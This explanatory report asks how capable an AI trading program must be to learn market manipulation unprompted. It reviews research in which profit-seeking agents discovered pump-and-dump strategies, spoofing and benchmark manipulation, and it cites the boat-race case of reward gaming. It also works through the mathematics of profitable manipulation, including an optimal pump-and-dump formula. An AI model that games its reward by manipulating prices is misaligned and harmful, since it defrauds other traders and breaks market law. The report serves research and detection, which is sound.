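# Whether AI systems need to be sophisticated to manipulate markets on their own

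## What does it mean for an AI to manipulate a market on its own?

Market manipulation means distorting the price of an asset to profit from it. Many countries forbid it. For most of its history, people carried it out, but today programs send many of the orders that exchanges receive. Some of these programs learn by trial and error which trades serve a goal set by the developer, usually profit. Such a program could learn to manipulate a market without anyone suggesting it.

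This report uses "autonomous manipulation" to mean manipulation that a program finds and carries out while pursuing a general goal such as profit, without being told to manipulate. In *Trading bots are evolving*, Butler reports that a spokesperson for the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, told Euronews that market manipulation by AI bots was "a realistic concern" but that the regulator had no specific information that it was already happening. Azzutti's legal dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (2024), found almost no public evidence that firms use the most relevant kind of learning program for live trading, though firms keep their systems secret. The evidence on autonomous manipulation therefore comes mostly from theory and from experiments in artificial markets, and it is still unclear how capable a program has to be before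 the danger is real.

### How an order moves a price

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, the list of offers waiting to trade. Cheridito and Weiss (2025) describe how it works in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*. A limit order sets a price and waits in the book until somebody accepts it or its owner cancels it. A market order has no set price and trades immediately with the best offer on the other side. The best bid is the highest price any waiting buyer offers, and the best ask is the lowest price any waiting seller will take. The mid-price is halfway between them, and traders usually treat it as "the" price. The spread is the gap between the best bid and the best ask.

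*Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example in which the best bid is 100.00 and the best ask is 100.50, so the mid-price is 100.25 and the spread is 0.50. Suppose 200 shares are for sale at 100.50 and the next sellers want 100.90. A market order to buy 200 shares takes all the shares at 100.50, which raises the best ask to 100.90 and the mid-price to 100.45, even though nothing has happened to the company. If 20,000 shares had been for sale at 100.50, the same order would not have moved the mid-price. Roughly, traders call a market liquid when its spread is narrow and it takes a large order to move the price.

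A trader's market impact is the change in price that their own orders cause. Part of it is mechanical, as in the example. Cheridito and Weiss distinguish this direct impact from indirect impact, which comes from other traders adjusting their orders in response. An order can have an effect without trading. *Combining Deep Learning on Order Books with Reinforcement Learning for Profitable Trading* (2023) points out that a new limit order inside the spread shifts the mid-price by itself. A buildup of waiting buy orders also makes a rise in the price more likely, so traders watch the order book for such signs.

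### Kinds of manipulation

Since every large order can move a price, movement alone proves little. Pirrong (2017), in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation*, defines manipulation as "intentional conduct that causes market prices to diverge from their competitive level" and insists on the difference between distorting a price and merely moving it. A trader who hears of a failed harvest and buys wheat also drives the price up, but towards where it belongs. (Whether a program can have the intention that this definition and much of the law call for is a separate problem.)

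The usual classification goes back to *Stock-Price Manipulation* (Allen and Gale, 1992). One category is action-based manipulation, in which the manipulator does something to the business or asset itself. The paper's example is the American Steel and Wire Company, whose managers sold the company's stock short, meaning they sold borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. They then announced that the mills would shut, bought the shares back after the price fell, and reopened the mills.

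Information-based manipulation works through falsehoods. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused the trader Paul Berliner of selling short while sending false rumours by instant message about Blackstone Group's acquisition of Alliance Data Systems. He settled the case, according to the trade publication Compliance Week.

A trader can carry out trade-based manipulation just by buying and selling, without lying or having any control over the company. In a pump-and-dump of this type, the trader buys heavily and the price rises. Other investors take the rise as a sign of good news and buy too, and the trader sells to them. Allen and Gale built a model in which this can work even on sensible investors. The manipulator in their model has no special knowledge of the company, but can still profit as long as the other investors think there is some chance that the buyer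 is well informed.

Two further forms matter for trading programs. One is spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. *An Overview of Market Manipulation* (Putniņš, 2019) counts it among the recent additions to older schemes such as pump-and-dump and bear raids. In the small order book above, a spoofer with shares to sell might post a bid for 5,000 shares just below 100.00. There now seem to be many buyers, so other traders raise their own bids, and the spoofer sells to them and cancels the large bid. In the first prosecution for spoofing, a US court found the trader Michael Coscia guilty in 2015, and he was sentenced to three years in prison. Spoofing doesn't fit neatly into the 1992 classification, because the spoofer uses only orders, but those orders mislead other traders as a false rumour would.

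The other form targets a benchmark or a closing price, a single published number on which the value of other contracts depends. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation*, a paper from the consultancy Brattle, explains that the manipulator deliberately trades at a loss to move this number and earns the money back on a larger position whose value follows it. If a trader loses 5,000 dollars lifting a closing price by one dollar, but holds a contract that pays 50,000 dollars for each dollar the close rises, the trader gains 45,000 dollars overall. Traders call one version of this "banging the close". Between June and December 2009, the high-speed trading firm Athena Capital used an algorithm called Gravy to move the closing prices of many Nasdaq stocks in the last seconds of the day. Athena paid a penalty of one million dollars in 2014.

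Commodity markets have a long record of another kind of manipulation, the corner, in which a trader demands delivery of more wheat or silver than the delivery point can readily supply. Pirrong counted 124 corners and similar squeezes in the United States between 1867 and 1921. A corner depends on warehouses and transport as well as trading, so it matters less for a program that only sends orders to an exchange.

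### Misuse, discovery and accident

Gravy was a program that manipulated prices, but people built it for that purpose. Azzutti calls this conscious misuse by humans, and includes cases where developers write nothing manipulative into the code but train the program towards manipulation with well-chosen data or feedback. In both cases the idea came from a person, however clever the software was.

Accidents are at the other end. In 2012, an automated order-routing system at the investment firm Knight Capital malfunctioned and disrupted the prices of many stocks. The losses nearly made the firm insolvent, and a competitor bought it. A malfunction like this can harm a market as much as fraud can, but it is not a strategy and requires no ability on the program's part.

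The subject here is discovery, which falls between misuse and accident. The developers ask for profit, and the program learns that it can make one by distorting the price. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a laboratory case in which Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman trained an agent only to maximise profit, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark.

The boundary between misuse and discovery is not always clear in experiments. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues (2016) gave their program a set of actions that already included spoofing and tested when it would choose to spoof. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) object that this design assumes the manipulation and tests only its timing. The objection is fair, because such an experiment can show when a profit-seeker will break the rules but gives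 little evidence of how much ability it takes to invent the manipulation.

### How a trading program learns

One technique the experiments use is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step the program receives a description of its situation (prices, the order book, its own holdings), takes an action such as buying 100 shares, and gets a reward, typically its profit or loss. Over many attempts it shifts towards actions that lead to more total reward, including reward that comes many steps later.

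Q-learning is a basic form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. Each cell holds an estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking that action in that situation. After each step, the program moves the estimate slightly towards the sum of the reward it just received and the highest estimate for its new situation. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which helps when there are too many situations to list.

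A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection. It starts with a large population of random strategies, scores them all, keeps the best, and fills the next generation with mixtures and random alterations of the survivors. The strategies can be very crude. In Mizuta's experiment in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020), each strategy was a fixed list of 800 instructions, each of which was "buy one share", "sell one share" or "do nothing".

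Any such program needs somewhere to practise. A backtest runs a strategy on recorded prices and adds up what it would have earned, but those prices don't react to the strategy's trades. If a program "buys" a million shares in a backtest, the next price is still the one in the record. Cheridito and Weiss note that recorded order books can be used to estimate a trade's direct impact, but not how other traders would have responded.

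A market simulator, or artificial market, uses programmed traders whose orders form the price, instead of a recording of past trading. Mizuta's simulator had 900 of these traders, and each based its orders on an estimate of the stock's true value, the price trend and some randomness. Every order the learning program sends changes what happens next, so the program can learn from its own impact on the market.

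### Five abilities

People who ask whether an AI has to be "sophisticated" to manipulate a market tend to picture one scale running from stupid to clever. At least five separate abilities hide in the word:

1. Learning one's own market impact, so that the program's behaviour comes to depend on what its orders do to the price.
2. Learning despite noise, which means picking out that effect from all the random movements that would have happened anyway. The usual measure of their size is volatility, the standard deviation sigma.
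3. Planning ahead: taking a loss or a risk now, such as buying at rising prices, for a gain that comes only later.
4. Anticipating other traders, whether in order to exploit them or to act together with them.
5. Using language, to read news, to spread a story or to come to an arrangement with others.

A system can be strong in one ability and very weak in another. Mizuta's genetic algorithm found a pump-and-dump strategy, so its search responded to market impact. But every run of the simulator reused the same random numbers, so identical trades always produced identical prices and the search had no noise to overcome. The winning strategy also didn't observe the market while it traded, because its 800 instructions were fixed from the start. It profited from trend-followers without containing any description of them. Whether that counts as anticipating other traders depends partly on how "anticipating"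 is defined, but it shows that selection over millions of trials can substitute for foresight.

Language models have almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran trading agents built on six models through 91 backtests and found no significant alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the market and to common investment styles cannot explain. The agents' decisions did no better than random stocks from the same sector. They bought the companies with the best news, yet earned just as much when Wang removed the headlines. But they followed instructions well. When Wang added one rule about holding cash, a GPT-based agent's share in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points, and the drop appeared in all six paired comparisons.

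Different forms of manipulation also draw on different parts of the list, so a program may be able to carry out one scheme but not another. Spreading a false rumour takes language, and spoofing works only if other traders react to the order book. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on informed AI speculators that could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising, a scheme that depends mainly on planning and anticipation.

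### Two intuitions

Many people's first reaction is that a program needs only a profit goal and feedback to manipulate a market. If distorting the price is profitable, a program that tries enough things and keeps what makes money will eventually do it, even without understanding markets or knowing that a rule exists. Azzutti compares this to a well-known case in which a program that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game learned to chase the targets that score points instead of finishing the race. Nobody would call that program a sophisticated cheat, since it found a gap in its reward by trial and error. Mizuta's crude lists of instructions fit the same pattern.

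Traders and economists often have the opposite reaction. Real prices move all day for reasons unrelated to any one program, so the feedback a program gets is mostly noise. Other traders also want to make money and would gladly take it from a clumsy manipulator. Fischel and Ross argued in 1991 that attempts at trade-based manipulation generally lose money.

The record of AI agents in live markets gives this view some support. *AI-Trader* (2025) found that strong general models of that year, including GPT-5, mostly traded poorly. *When Agents Trade* (2025) concluded instead that such agents can trade profitably in real time, but one of its agent designs had returns on Tesla stock ranging from a loss of 38.72% to a gain of 21.91%, depending on the language model it used. Luck could account for much of that range. When Wang repeated a backtest with the same model and changed only the random seed,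 the two returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average.

These results are less relevant to manipulation than they seem. Stock picking requires forecasting prices that other people set, but a manipulator partly sets the price itself, which even a poor forecaster might be able to do. Wang's agents also traded in backtests, where even a skilled agent could not have moved prices.

Tsaknaki and colleagues come closer to a direct test, and their results partly support both sides. They put a deep reinforcement learning program into a simulated market where profitable manipulation was possible and varied the volatility. At intermediate volatility, the program found manipulative strategies that made money, even with quite limited training data and no knowledge of how the market worked. At high volatility it failed, as did a rival method that started with the correct equations for the market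 and only had to estimate the numbers in them.

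## When does moving the price pay?

Tsaknaki and colleagues had to pick a market where manipulation was profitable, because in many markets it isn't. A trader who pushes a price up by buying pays the rising price. Selling pushes the price back down, so the trader receives the falling price.

Suppose a share costs 100, buying one share raises the price by 1, and every order trades at the average of the prices before and after it. Four single-share purchases trade at 100.50, 101.50, 102.50 and 103.50, so they cost 408 in total and leave the price at 104. The four shares are worth 416 at that price, but selling them lowers it. If impact is linear, an order four times as large moves the price four times as far, so selling all four at once takes the price back to 100. The shares sell for 102 each, or 408 in total, and the trader earns nothing.

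Now suppose impact follows the square root of volume. A single share still moves the price by 1, but four shares sold together move it by only 2. The price falls from 104 to 102, the four shares sell at 103 each for a total of 412, and the trader earns 4. The trader ends with no shares and the price is 2 higher than at the start, so the trader can repeat the trades.

The trader profits by splitting the purchases and bundling the sale. If impact grew faster than volume, the trader would do the reverse. For example, if impact equals the square of volume, buying four shares together costs 432, and selling them one at a time brings in 456.

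A round trip is a series of trades that starts and ends with no holding in the asset. A dynamic arbitrage is a round trip with a positive expected profit that comes only from the trader's own market impact. Much of the mathematical literature calls this "price manipulation", although the legal term covers much more.

### Permanent and temporary impact

Permanent impact is the part of a price change that lasts after the trade. Temporary impact affects only the price of that trade. Tsaknaki and colleagues use a standard model with both parts, in which time runs in steps and the trader buys some volume at each step:

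new price = old price + θ × volume^δ + noise

price paid = old price + κ × volume

For a sale, both impact terms become negative. θ (theta) sets the size of the permanent impact and δ (delta) sets its curvature, with δ = 1 giving a linear impact and δ = 0.5 a square-root one. Temporary impact is linear, with size κ (kappa). The noise averages zero and has volatility σ.

The rule for the price paid differs from the averaging rule above, and the difference can decide whether the trader makes money. With θ = 1 and κ = 0.5, the four single purchases still cost 408. But the four-share sale now trades at 104 − 0.5 × 4 = 102, so the trader only breaks even, no matter how curved the permanent impact is. Selling in one block lowers the cost of permanent impact but raises the cost of temporary impact.

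### Which markets rule out dynamic arbitrage

*Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) proves that if impact works the same way at all times, permanent impact has to be linear. Otherwise a trader who can trade often enough has a profitable round trip. The proof constructs such a round trip for each way impact could be nonlinear. If buying a given amount moves the price more than selling it does, the trader buys that amount repeatedly, then sells it the same number of times. If a large order's impact is more or less than proportional to its size, the trader combines large and small orders as in the example.

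Ordinary trading costs don't necessarily make moving the price unprofitable. With repeated buying and selling, the gain grows with the square of the number of trades, while the temporary costs grow only in proportion to the number of trades. The expected profit can therefore grow without limit, even relative to its risk. Huberman and Stanzl call this a quasi-arbitrage.

Linear impact is safe because, apart from noise and other people's trades, the price then depends only on how many shares the trader holds. The price is 100 when the trader holds no shares and 104 when the trader holds four, however the trader got there. The trader therefore sells each share on the way down at the same price they paid for it on the way up. With curved impact, the price also depends on how the trader reached the holding, so the trader can choose a sequence of trades that leaves the price higher at the same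 holding.

Temporary impact is much less constrained. Huberman and Stanzl show that, with linear permanent impact, profitable manipulation is ruled out if an order's immediate effect on its own price is symmetric and at least half its permanent effect. The averaging rule in the four-share example gives exactly half.

*No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact* (Gatheral, 2010) extends the argument to impact that fades, and shows that whether dynamic arbitrage is ruled out depends on both the shape of the impact and how it fades. For example, if impact fades exponentially, it must be linear to rule out dynamic arbitrage. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (Guéant, 2013) restates the permanent case as a theorem: linear permanent impact rules out dynamic arbitrage whatever the other costs, while any other shape allows it if there are no other costs.

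Even linear price impact can allow profitable manipulation if its strength changes over time. In one of Huberman and Stanzl's examples, the price starts at 10, and each share bought in the first two periods raises it by 1 immediately and permanently. In the third period, trades don't move the price. A trader buys one share at 11 and one at 12, then sells both at 12 and earns 1. The trader needs a thin market when buying and a deep one when selling. *Convex Modeling of Price Cross-Impact over Time* (2026) notes the same risk in a model where impact fades and liquidity varies.

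Curved impact doesn't always make manipulation profitable, though. Guéant avoided the linear rule by letting the effect of each trade shrink with the volume the trader has already bought. In the example, the first share raises the price by 1, the second by 0.41, the third by 0.32 and the fourth by 0.27. The total rise follows the square root, but selling the shares lowers the price by the same steps in reverse, so the trader earns nothing. Guéant attributes the shrinking effect to other participants, who notice the buying, expect more volume and add their own orders, which absorb the later purchases.

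*Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models* (Lee, 2026) studies price impact that fades according to a power law, which is slower than exponential fading. It finds that if the square root applies to each trade separately, a profitable round trip always exists before other costs. The trader buys a little, then alternates quickly between slow buying and fast selling, which raises the price without adding to the holding, and finally sells the shares bought at the start. But if the square root applies to the accumulated pressure of all past trades, no round trip is profitable. Measuring square-root impact is therefore not enough to tell whether a market is open to manipulation.

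### The two-speed pump-and-dump

Building on a 2016 book by Guéant, Tsaknaki and colleagues worked out the best round trip with only two trading speeds in their model. The trader buys α shares at each of the first n steps, then sells at a constant rate over the remaining T − n steps until nothing is left. The expected profit is

A × α^(1+δ) − B × α²

where

A = (nθ/2) × [(n + 1) − (T − n − 1) × (n/(T − n))^δ]

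B = κ × [n + n²/(T − n)]

The first term is the gain from permanent impact and the second is the temporary cost. When δ is below 1, the cost shrinks faster than the gain as α gets smaller. So whenever A is positive, a small enough manipulation makes money. For a given n, the best buying speed is

α = [(1 + δ)A / (2B)]^(1/(1−δ))

and the trader tries every n to find the best switching point.

With the paper's values (T = 21, δ = 0.1, θ = 0.0001, κ = 0.0003), the formula gives a strategy of buying about 0.18 shares at each of the first 18 steps and selling about 1.1 at each of the last three. The units of volume are arbitrary, but the pattern is a slow pump followed by a fast dump. The expected profit is about 0.001, which is small compared with the random price movements in the paper's experiments.

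A δ of 0.1 also implies far more curvature than most estimates of δ for real markets, which are around 0.5. With δ = 0.5 and the other values unchanged, the best two-speed profit falls to about 0.00006, roughly 5% of the profit at δ = 0.1.

### Does real impact work this way?

The best evidence on the shape of impact concerns metaorders, which are large orders that a trader splits into many smaller ones. Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud (2025), in *Generating realistic metaorders from public data*, give the usual formula:

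impact = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Here Q is the size of the metaorder, V is the day's trading volume, σ is the day's volatility, and Y is usually between 0.5 and 1. If a stock has a daily volatility of 2% and Y is 0.5, buying 1% of the day's volume raises the price by about 0.1%, and buying 4% raises it by about 0.2%. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024), a survey of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, lists earlier estimates of the exponent, most of them near 0.5 and some higher, such as 0.7 for one Spanish sample.

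This is less encouraging for a manipulator than it first looks. The four-share trick works only if four separate purchases move the price further than one purchase of four. Maitrier and colleagues report that a metaorder's impact hardly depends on how long it takes, and that its later pieces move the price less than its earlier ones. If the trick followed that pattern, four single purchases would lift the price to about 102, and selling the four shares together would take it back to 100.

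In the model of Tsaknaki and colleagues, by contrast, spreading the same purchase over ten times as many steps makes its permanent impact about 3.2 times as large when δ = 0.5. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, say that metaorders of equal size have essentially the same impact whether they make up 0.1% or 1% of trading while they run. This result is an average over ordinary orders, so it doesn't rule out profitable manipulation in a thinly traded stock or at a quiet hour. But it suggests that the simplest version of the trick relies on impact depending on the speed of execution, which is mostly not the case in real markets.

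Researchers also disagree about how much of the impact lasts. An early view was that about two-thirds of the peak impact is permanent. *Beyond the square root* (2014) found a level close to that, but didn't follow prices into later days. *Slow decay of impact in equity markets* (2014) removed the influence of other trades and of predictable price movements, and its results were consistent with impact vanishing completely. A 2019 paper with the same main title found that about four-fifths of the impact remained at the next day's close and about half after some 50 days.

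The disagreement is hard to resolve because random price movements accumulate while the impact fades. Maitrier and colleagues point out that the variance of the price grows in proportion to the time since the last trade, so the effect becomes harder to see the longer researchers wait. They built artificial metaorders from public trading records and found that the impact falls quickly at first and then slowly. About a quarter of it is gone once as much time has passed as the buying took.

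That would be just enough to eliminate the profit in the four-share example. If the price falls from 104 to 103 before the sale, the four shares sell for an average of 102, or 408 in total.

A manipulator may do worse than these averages. The 2019 paper argues that the impact of well-informed investors should last, because they push the price toward its correct level, while the impact of uninformed investors should fade to nothing. The measured averages mix both groups, so even one-half or two-thirds could be too high for a manipulator who knows nothing about the company.

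Trading costs reduce the profit further. In the four-share example, a spread of 1 adds 0.50 to the price of each share bought and takes 0.50 off the price of each share sold. Over the eight shares traded, that comes to 4, which is the whole profit.

Lee shows more generally that a spread and a cost that rises with the square of trading speed can together remove every profitable round trip if they are large enough, although neither can do so alone. A spread stops small manipulations but not large ones, because its cost grows only with α while the gain in the two-speed formula grows with α^(1+δ). The squared cost stops only the large ones. With the values of Tsaknaki and colleagues, adding a spread of about 0.0006 to the model would make every two-speed round trip unprofitable.

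### Followers who carry the price further

Manipulation can still pay when price impact is linear if other traders react to price changes. Huberman and Stanzl assume that other traders' orders are random, average zero and don't depend on the manipulator's earlier trades. Feedback traders violate that assumption because they buy after prices rise and sell after prices fall.

In the earlier four-share example with linear impact, the trader spends 408 and lifts the price to 104. Feedback traders see the rise and buy, which lifts the price to 107. The trader then sells the four shares at an average of 105, which lowers the price to 103 and brings in 420, for a profit of 12. The feedback traders pay for this profit if the price later returns to 100.

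Allen and Gale showed with a model that manipulation can pay even when the other traders aren't foolish. Huberman and Stanzl add that such manipulation doesn't destroy the market there because Allen and Gale's model limits how much each trader can trade.

The manipulator can lose money if investors with a good idea of the company's value sell as the price rises. If they push the price down to 102 before the manipulator sells, the manipulator gets only 400 for the four shares and loses 8.

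### A position that gains when the price moves

Banging the close instead makes money through a position outside the shares, such as a derivative, a contract whose value depends on the share price. Proofs that no round trip is profitable usually cover only the trades themselves, and leave out any payoff from another contract, which would add to the trader's profit. For example, *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (2025) models an option dealer whose own trades move the share price, and proves that a round trip in the shares earns nothing.

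Suppose the trader has a contract that pays 10 for every point by which the closing price exceeds 100. Impact is linear and, to make things hard for the manipulator, vanishes overnight. The trader buys four shares for 408 just before the close, and the stock closes at 104. The next morning the price is back at 100, and selling the four shares pushes it down to 96 and brings in 392, a loss of 16. The contract pays 40, so the trader gains 24 overall. A spread of 1 would reduce the gain to 20.

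In this example, pushing the close up by x points costs x² and earns 10x. The most profitable push is five points, which costs 25 and earns 50. Doubling the contract's size doubles that push and quadruples the profit. The scheme works without curvature or followers. The impact has to last only until the exchange sets the closing price, so the dispute about permanent impact hardly matters here.

### What each kind of profit demands of a program

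Of the five abilities in the previous section, a program that profits from its own price impact depends most on the first two. Knowing that buying raises the price is not enough, because the program has to respond to the curvature of impact or its changes over time. The gains are small, so it also has to distinguish them from noise. It needs some planning, since it holds shares at a paper profit that it can't simply cash in, but it doesn't have to anticipate anyone or use language.

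When other traders follow a price rise, it is easier to profit from starting one, but the trades are harder to time. The program needs a strategy that fits how the followers react, buying early enough to start the rise and selling before they stop buying. Like Mizuta's lists of instructions, it could do this without any representation of other traders.

Profiting from an outside position takes the least knowledge of the market. The program needs only a rough sense of which way an order pushes the price and by how much. A larger contract justifies a larger push, which is easier to distinguish from noise. The program must accept a loss on the shares before or after the contract pays, and it needs a reward that counts both positions. If its developers reward it only for profits on the shares, its only feedback from the example above is a loss of 16, and it will learn to avoid the trade.

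## Must the AI be able to see its own effect on prices?

A program can learn about its market impact from a reward only if its orders change the prices that determine the reward. Mizuta had a genetic algorithm search for profitable trades in a simulated market that reacted to every order and, for comparison, on a fixed record of prices. The algorithm found a pump-and-dump only in the market that reacted.

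### The market that reacted

The other 900 traders in the simulation all followed the same rule. Before ordering, each worked out how far it expected the price to move:

expected return = [w₁ × ln(fundamental value / price) + w₂ × ln(price / earlier price) + w₃ × random number] / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

The first term is positive when the stock costs less than its fundamental value, which the simulator keeps constant. The second is positive when the price has been rising, and the third is noise. Each trader has its own weights.

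Mizuta capped w₂, the weight on the trend, at 100 and the other two weights at 1. Suppose the fundamental value is 10,000 and the price has just risen from 10,000 to 10,100. A trader with weights in the middle of each range (0.5, 50 and 0.5) expects a further rise of almost 1%, although the price is already 1% above the fundamental value. With equal weights on value and trend, the two terms would cancel out.

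The learning program follows a list of 800 instructions, each to buy, sell or do nothing, so there are 3^800 possible lists, a number with 382 digits. The genetic algorithm tried 10,000 lists in each of 1,500 generations, so it ran the market 15 million times, and it scored every list on profit alone. Following the winning list, the program bought early, which raised the price. The other traders followed the trend and pushed the price higher, and the program sold at the higher prices. Mizuta had not labelled any action as manipulation.

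Since the list was fixed before trading began, the program's impact only had to affect the scores during training.

### Why the fixed prices taught it nothing

In the backtest, the program bought only when the price was below the fundamental value. The arithmetic of the score largely explains this. Let v be the number of shares the program buys at a given step (negative for a sale), p the recorded price at that step and F the value assigned to any shares left at the end. Then

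profit = sum over all steps of v × (F − p)

Because the prices are fixed, the profit from each trade does not depend on the others. If F is 10,000, buying a share at 9,900 adds 100 to the profit, whatever the program does before or afterwards. The program therefore cannot improve a later sale by buying first. In a market that reacts, p depends on all the program's earlier trades, so a purchase can be worth making just for its effect on later prices.

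Mizuta valued leftover shares at the fundamental price, so every purchase below that price was a guaranteed gain. This scoring rule rewards the program's apparent restraint in the backtest, and so the restraint doesn't show that backtests generally produce cautious traders.

### How much the experiment proves

Mizuta ran the whole procedure once. The search is partly random, so a second run might have found a different strategy or a less profitable one.

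Every candidate also faced the same random numbers, so the experiment can't show how well a program learns under changing noise.

There is also no useful way to test the winning list on new data. An instruction to buy at a certain step suits one particular sequence of orders, and the list can't adjust if the followers arrive later.

The strong trend-following made a pump-and-dump easier to find. If the weights are spread evenly up to their maximums, only about one trader in 200 puts more weight on value than on the trend. Mizuta, Yagi and Takashima (2022), in *Instability of financial markets by optimizing investment strategies*, used the same maximums and showed that their market reproduces frequent extreme movements and clustered volatility, two well-known features of real prices. This supports the setup somewhat, but a market with fewer trend-followers might reproduce those features too.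 Mizuta et al. also say that such models can reveal possible mechanisms but can't forecast real markets.

The way leftover shares were valued could have helped or hindered manipulation. The program could not profit by pushing the price up and counting its unsold shares at the inflated price, but it also never had to push the price down by selling them.

The experiment shows that a crude search can find a manipulative strategy in a favourable market, but it provides little evidence of how often it would do so in other markets.

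*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) removes some of these weaknesses. It uses an evolutionary method to train a small neural network that trades against 20,000 simulated retail investors, who tend to buy after the price has risen over five days. Because the network responds to the market as it trades, the paper could test it with 20 different sets of random numbers. The network made money in all 20, with an average return of 37.7% over 2,000 trading days, or roughly 4% a year.

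The network had no input that measured its own effect on prices, but it repeatedly bought shares for about 26 days, pushed the price up for 38, sold for 130 and then waited for 28 before starting again. Even a smaller version that received only the price and its own holding found the same pattern.

This market favoured manipulation in other ways. The price moved with the square root of each day's net demand, and the network could raise the price by placing simultaneous buy and sell orders, a practice known as wash trading. But wash trading wasn't essential, since the average return rose slightly when Zhou and colleagues removed its effect on the price. The network was also a very large investor, holding about 15% of the tradable shares at its peak.

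The "necessary" in the title applies only to self-sustaining cycles in a simplified set of equations. Manipulation can be profitable without square-root impact, as it was in the earlier example with feedback traders, where impact was linear.

### Is it safe to train a program by backtest?

Mizuta infers from the comparison that training by backtest is safe, because a program can't learn to exploit a price impact that is missing from its training. The profit formula above supports this for a plain backtest on fixed prices. But developers have good reasons to move away from plain backtests. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a program trained on a fixed price record can learn tricks that work only in the backtest.

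A firm that trades in large volumes wants its programs to have information about how their orders affect prices, so that they can keep the effect small. The same information is useful for manipulation, and a program can get it in several ways.

#### An impact formula in the backtest

A developer can keep the recorded prices and add an estimate of the program's impact. The formula used for that estimate determines whether manipulation is profitable. If impact is only an extra cost on each trade and later prices stay the same, the program learns to trade less.

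But if the developer makes each order change all later prices by the square root of its size, the program can profit from its own effect on prices. Under the averaging rule from the earlier four-share example, it can buy four shares one at a time for 408 and sell them together for 412. In trying to make the backtest more realistic, the developer has accidentally created a reward for moving the price.

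The rival method in Tsaknaki and colleagues' experiment used a formula for price impact. They simulated ordinary purchases, each spread evenly over time, to estimate the size and curvature of the impact. A standard optimiser then searched for the best round trip under those estimates. This method can find manipulation by calculation, without having tried it, and it did better than reinforcement learning at low volatility.

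#### Records of other people's orders

An order history contains some information about what a new order would do, which a price history lacks. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons on a million limit orders from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The network learned to predict how the price would move in the second after an order. They could then change the size and position of a hypothetical order and see how the prediction changed.

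They wanted to detect spoofing. For each real order, they calculated whether it would have helped a spoofer who wanted to trade on the other side, after allowing for the risk that somebody accepts the fake order. Of 8.6 million large bitcoin orders placed over four days, 31% passed this test, though many of these could have been honest orders that happened to have the right size and position. But a spoofer could use the same calculation to choose orders without any practice in the market.

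The weakness of this approach is that traders' orders depend on where they expect the price to go. If traders tend to post large bids after seeing signs of a rise, the network will count some of that rise as an effect of the bids. A program that relied on the network's predictions could overestimate how much its own orders move the price.

#### Simulated markets

Market simulators differ in how much of a program's impact on the market they include. Cheridito and Weiss trained their program in three simulated markets. In the simplest, the other traders behaved randomly and didn't react to anyone. A program trained there can learn that large orders use up the waiting offers, but it can't learn to get other traders to follow its trades.

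*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) describes a training environment halfway between a backtest and a full simulation. The learning programs' orders join a fixed stream of recorded orders, and a simulated exchange matches them all. The programs can trade with the recorded orders and use them up, but the people who placed those orders can't react.

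For years, the alternative was to program the other traders by hand. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) noted in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* that such a market responds to the strategy being tested, but that it is unclear whether the response is realistic. Newer simulators learn the traders' behaviour from data. For *TradeFM*, Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues (2026) trained a model at J.P. Morgan on billions of trading records from more than 9,000 US stocks. The model generates an order, a simulated exchange carries it out, and the new state of the market becomes part of the model's next input. The researchers propose using this simulated market to train trading programs.

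However, a model that generates realistic prices may not respond realistically to a new trader. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models that had learned only to predict the next message in a record of orders. They inserted a series of 100 small orders into each model's market for five Nasdaq stocks. To separate the model's reaction from the orders' mechanical effect on the order book, they did a second run in which the exchange filled the same orders but the model didn't receive them as input.

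All five models reacted to the orders on all five stocks. The price moved at least three times as far when the model received the orders, while a plain replay of the record showed no impact. But the reaction was far too strong. For the chipmaker AMD, it was four to seventeen times as large as in real markets. It also showed no credible sign of fading after the orders stopped, and in most cases the price kept moving in the same direction.

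Fading can wipe out a manipulator's profit, as it did in the four-share example, so a program trained in one of these markets could learn a pump-and-dump that would lose money on a real exchange. If its developers then let it trade on one, it would still distort prices, at least until they noticed the losses.

A third kind of simulator fills the order book with programs that are learning to trade. *Agentic Limit Order Books* (Rosenzweig, 2026) compares testing on historical prices to studying old chess games, and testing against learning programs to playing a chess engine. In Rosenzweig's simulated market, the effect of one large order faded when volatility was low. Above a volatility of about 4.2 ticks (a tick is the smallest possible price change), the order set off a cascade that moved the price further. Programs trained in the calm market would learn that a large order's effect on the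 price fades, while programs trained in the volatile market would learn that it lasts.

#### Live trading and written knowledge

Live trading avoids the problem of realism because the real market reacts to the program's trades. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names speed and cost as the two main drawbacks of learning this way, because the program has to wait for real events and loses money on its mistakes. If each of the 15 million trials in Mizuta's search took one trading day on a real exchange, the search would last about 60,000 years. A more practical approach is to train the program in a simulator first, so that it needs far fewer trials to adjust to the live market.

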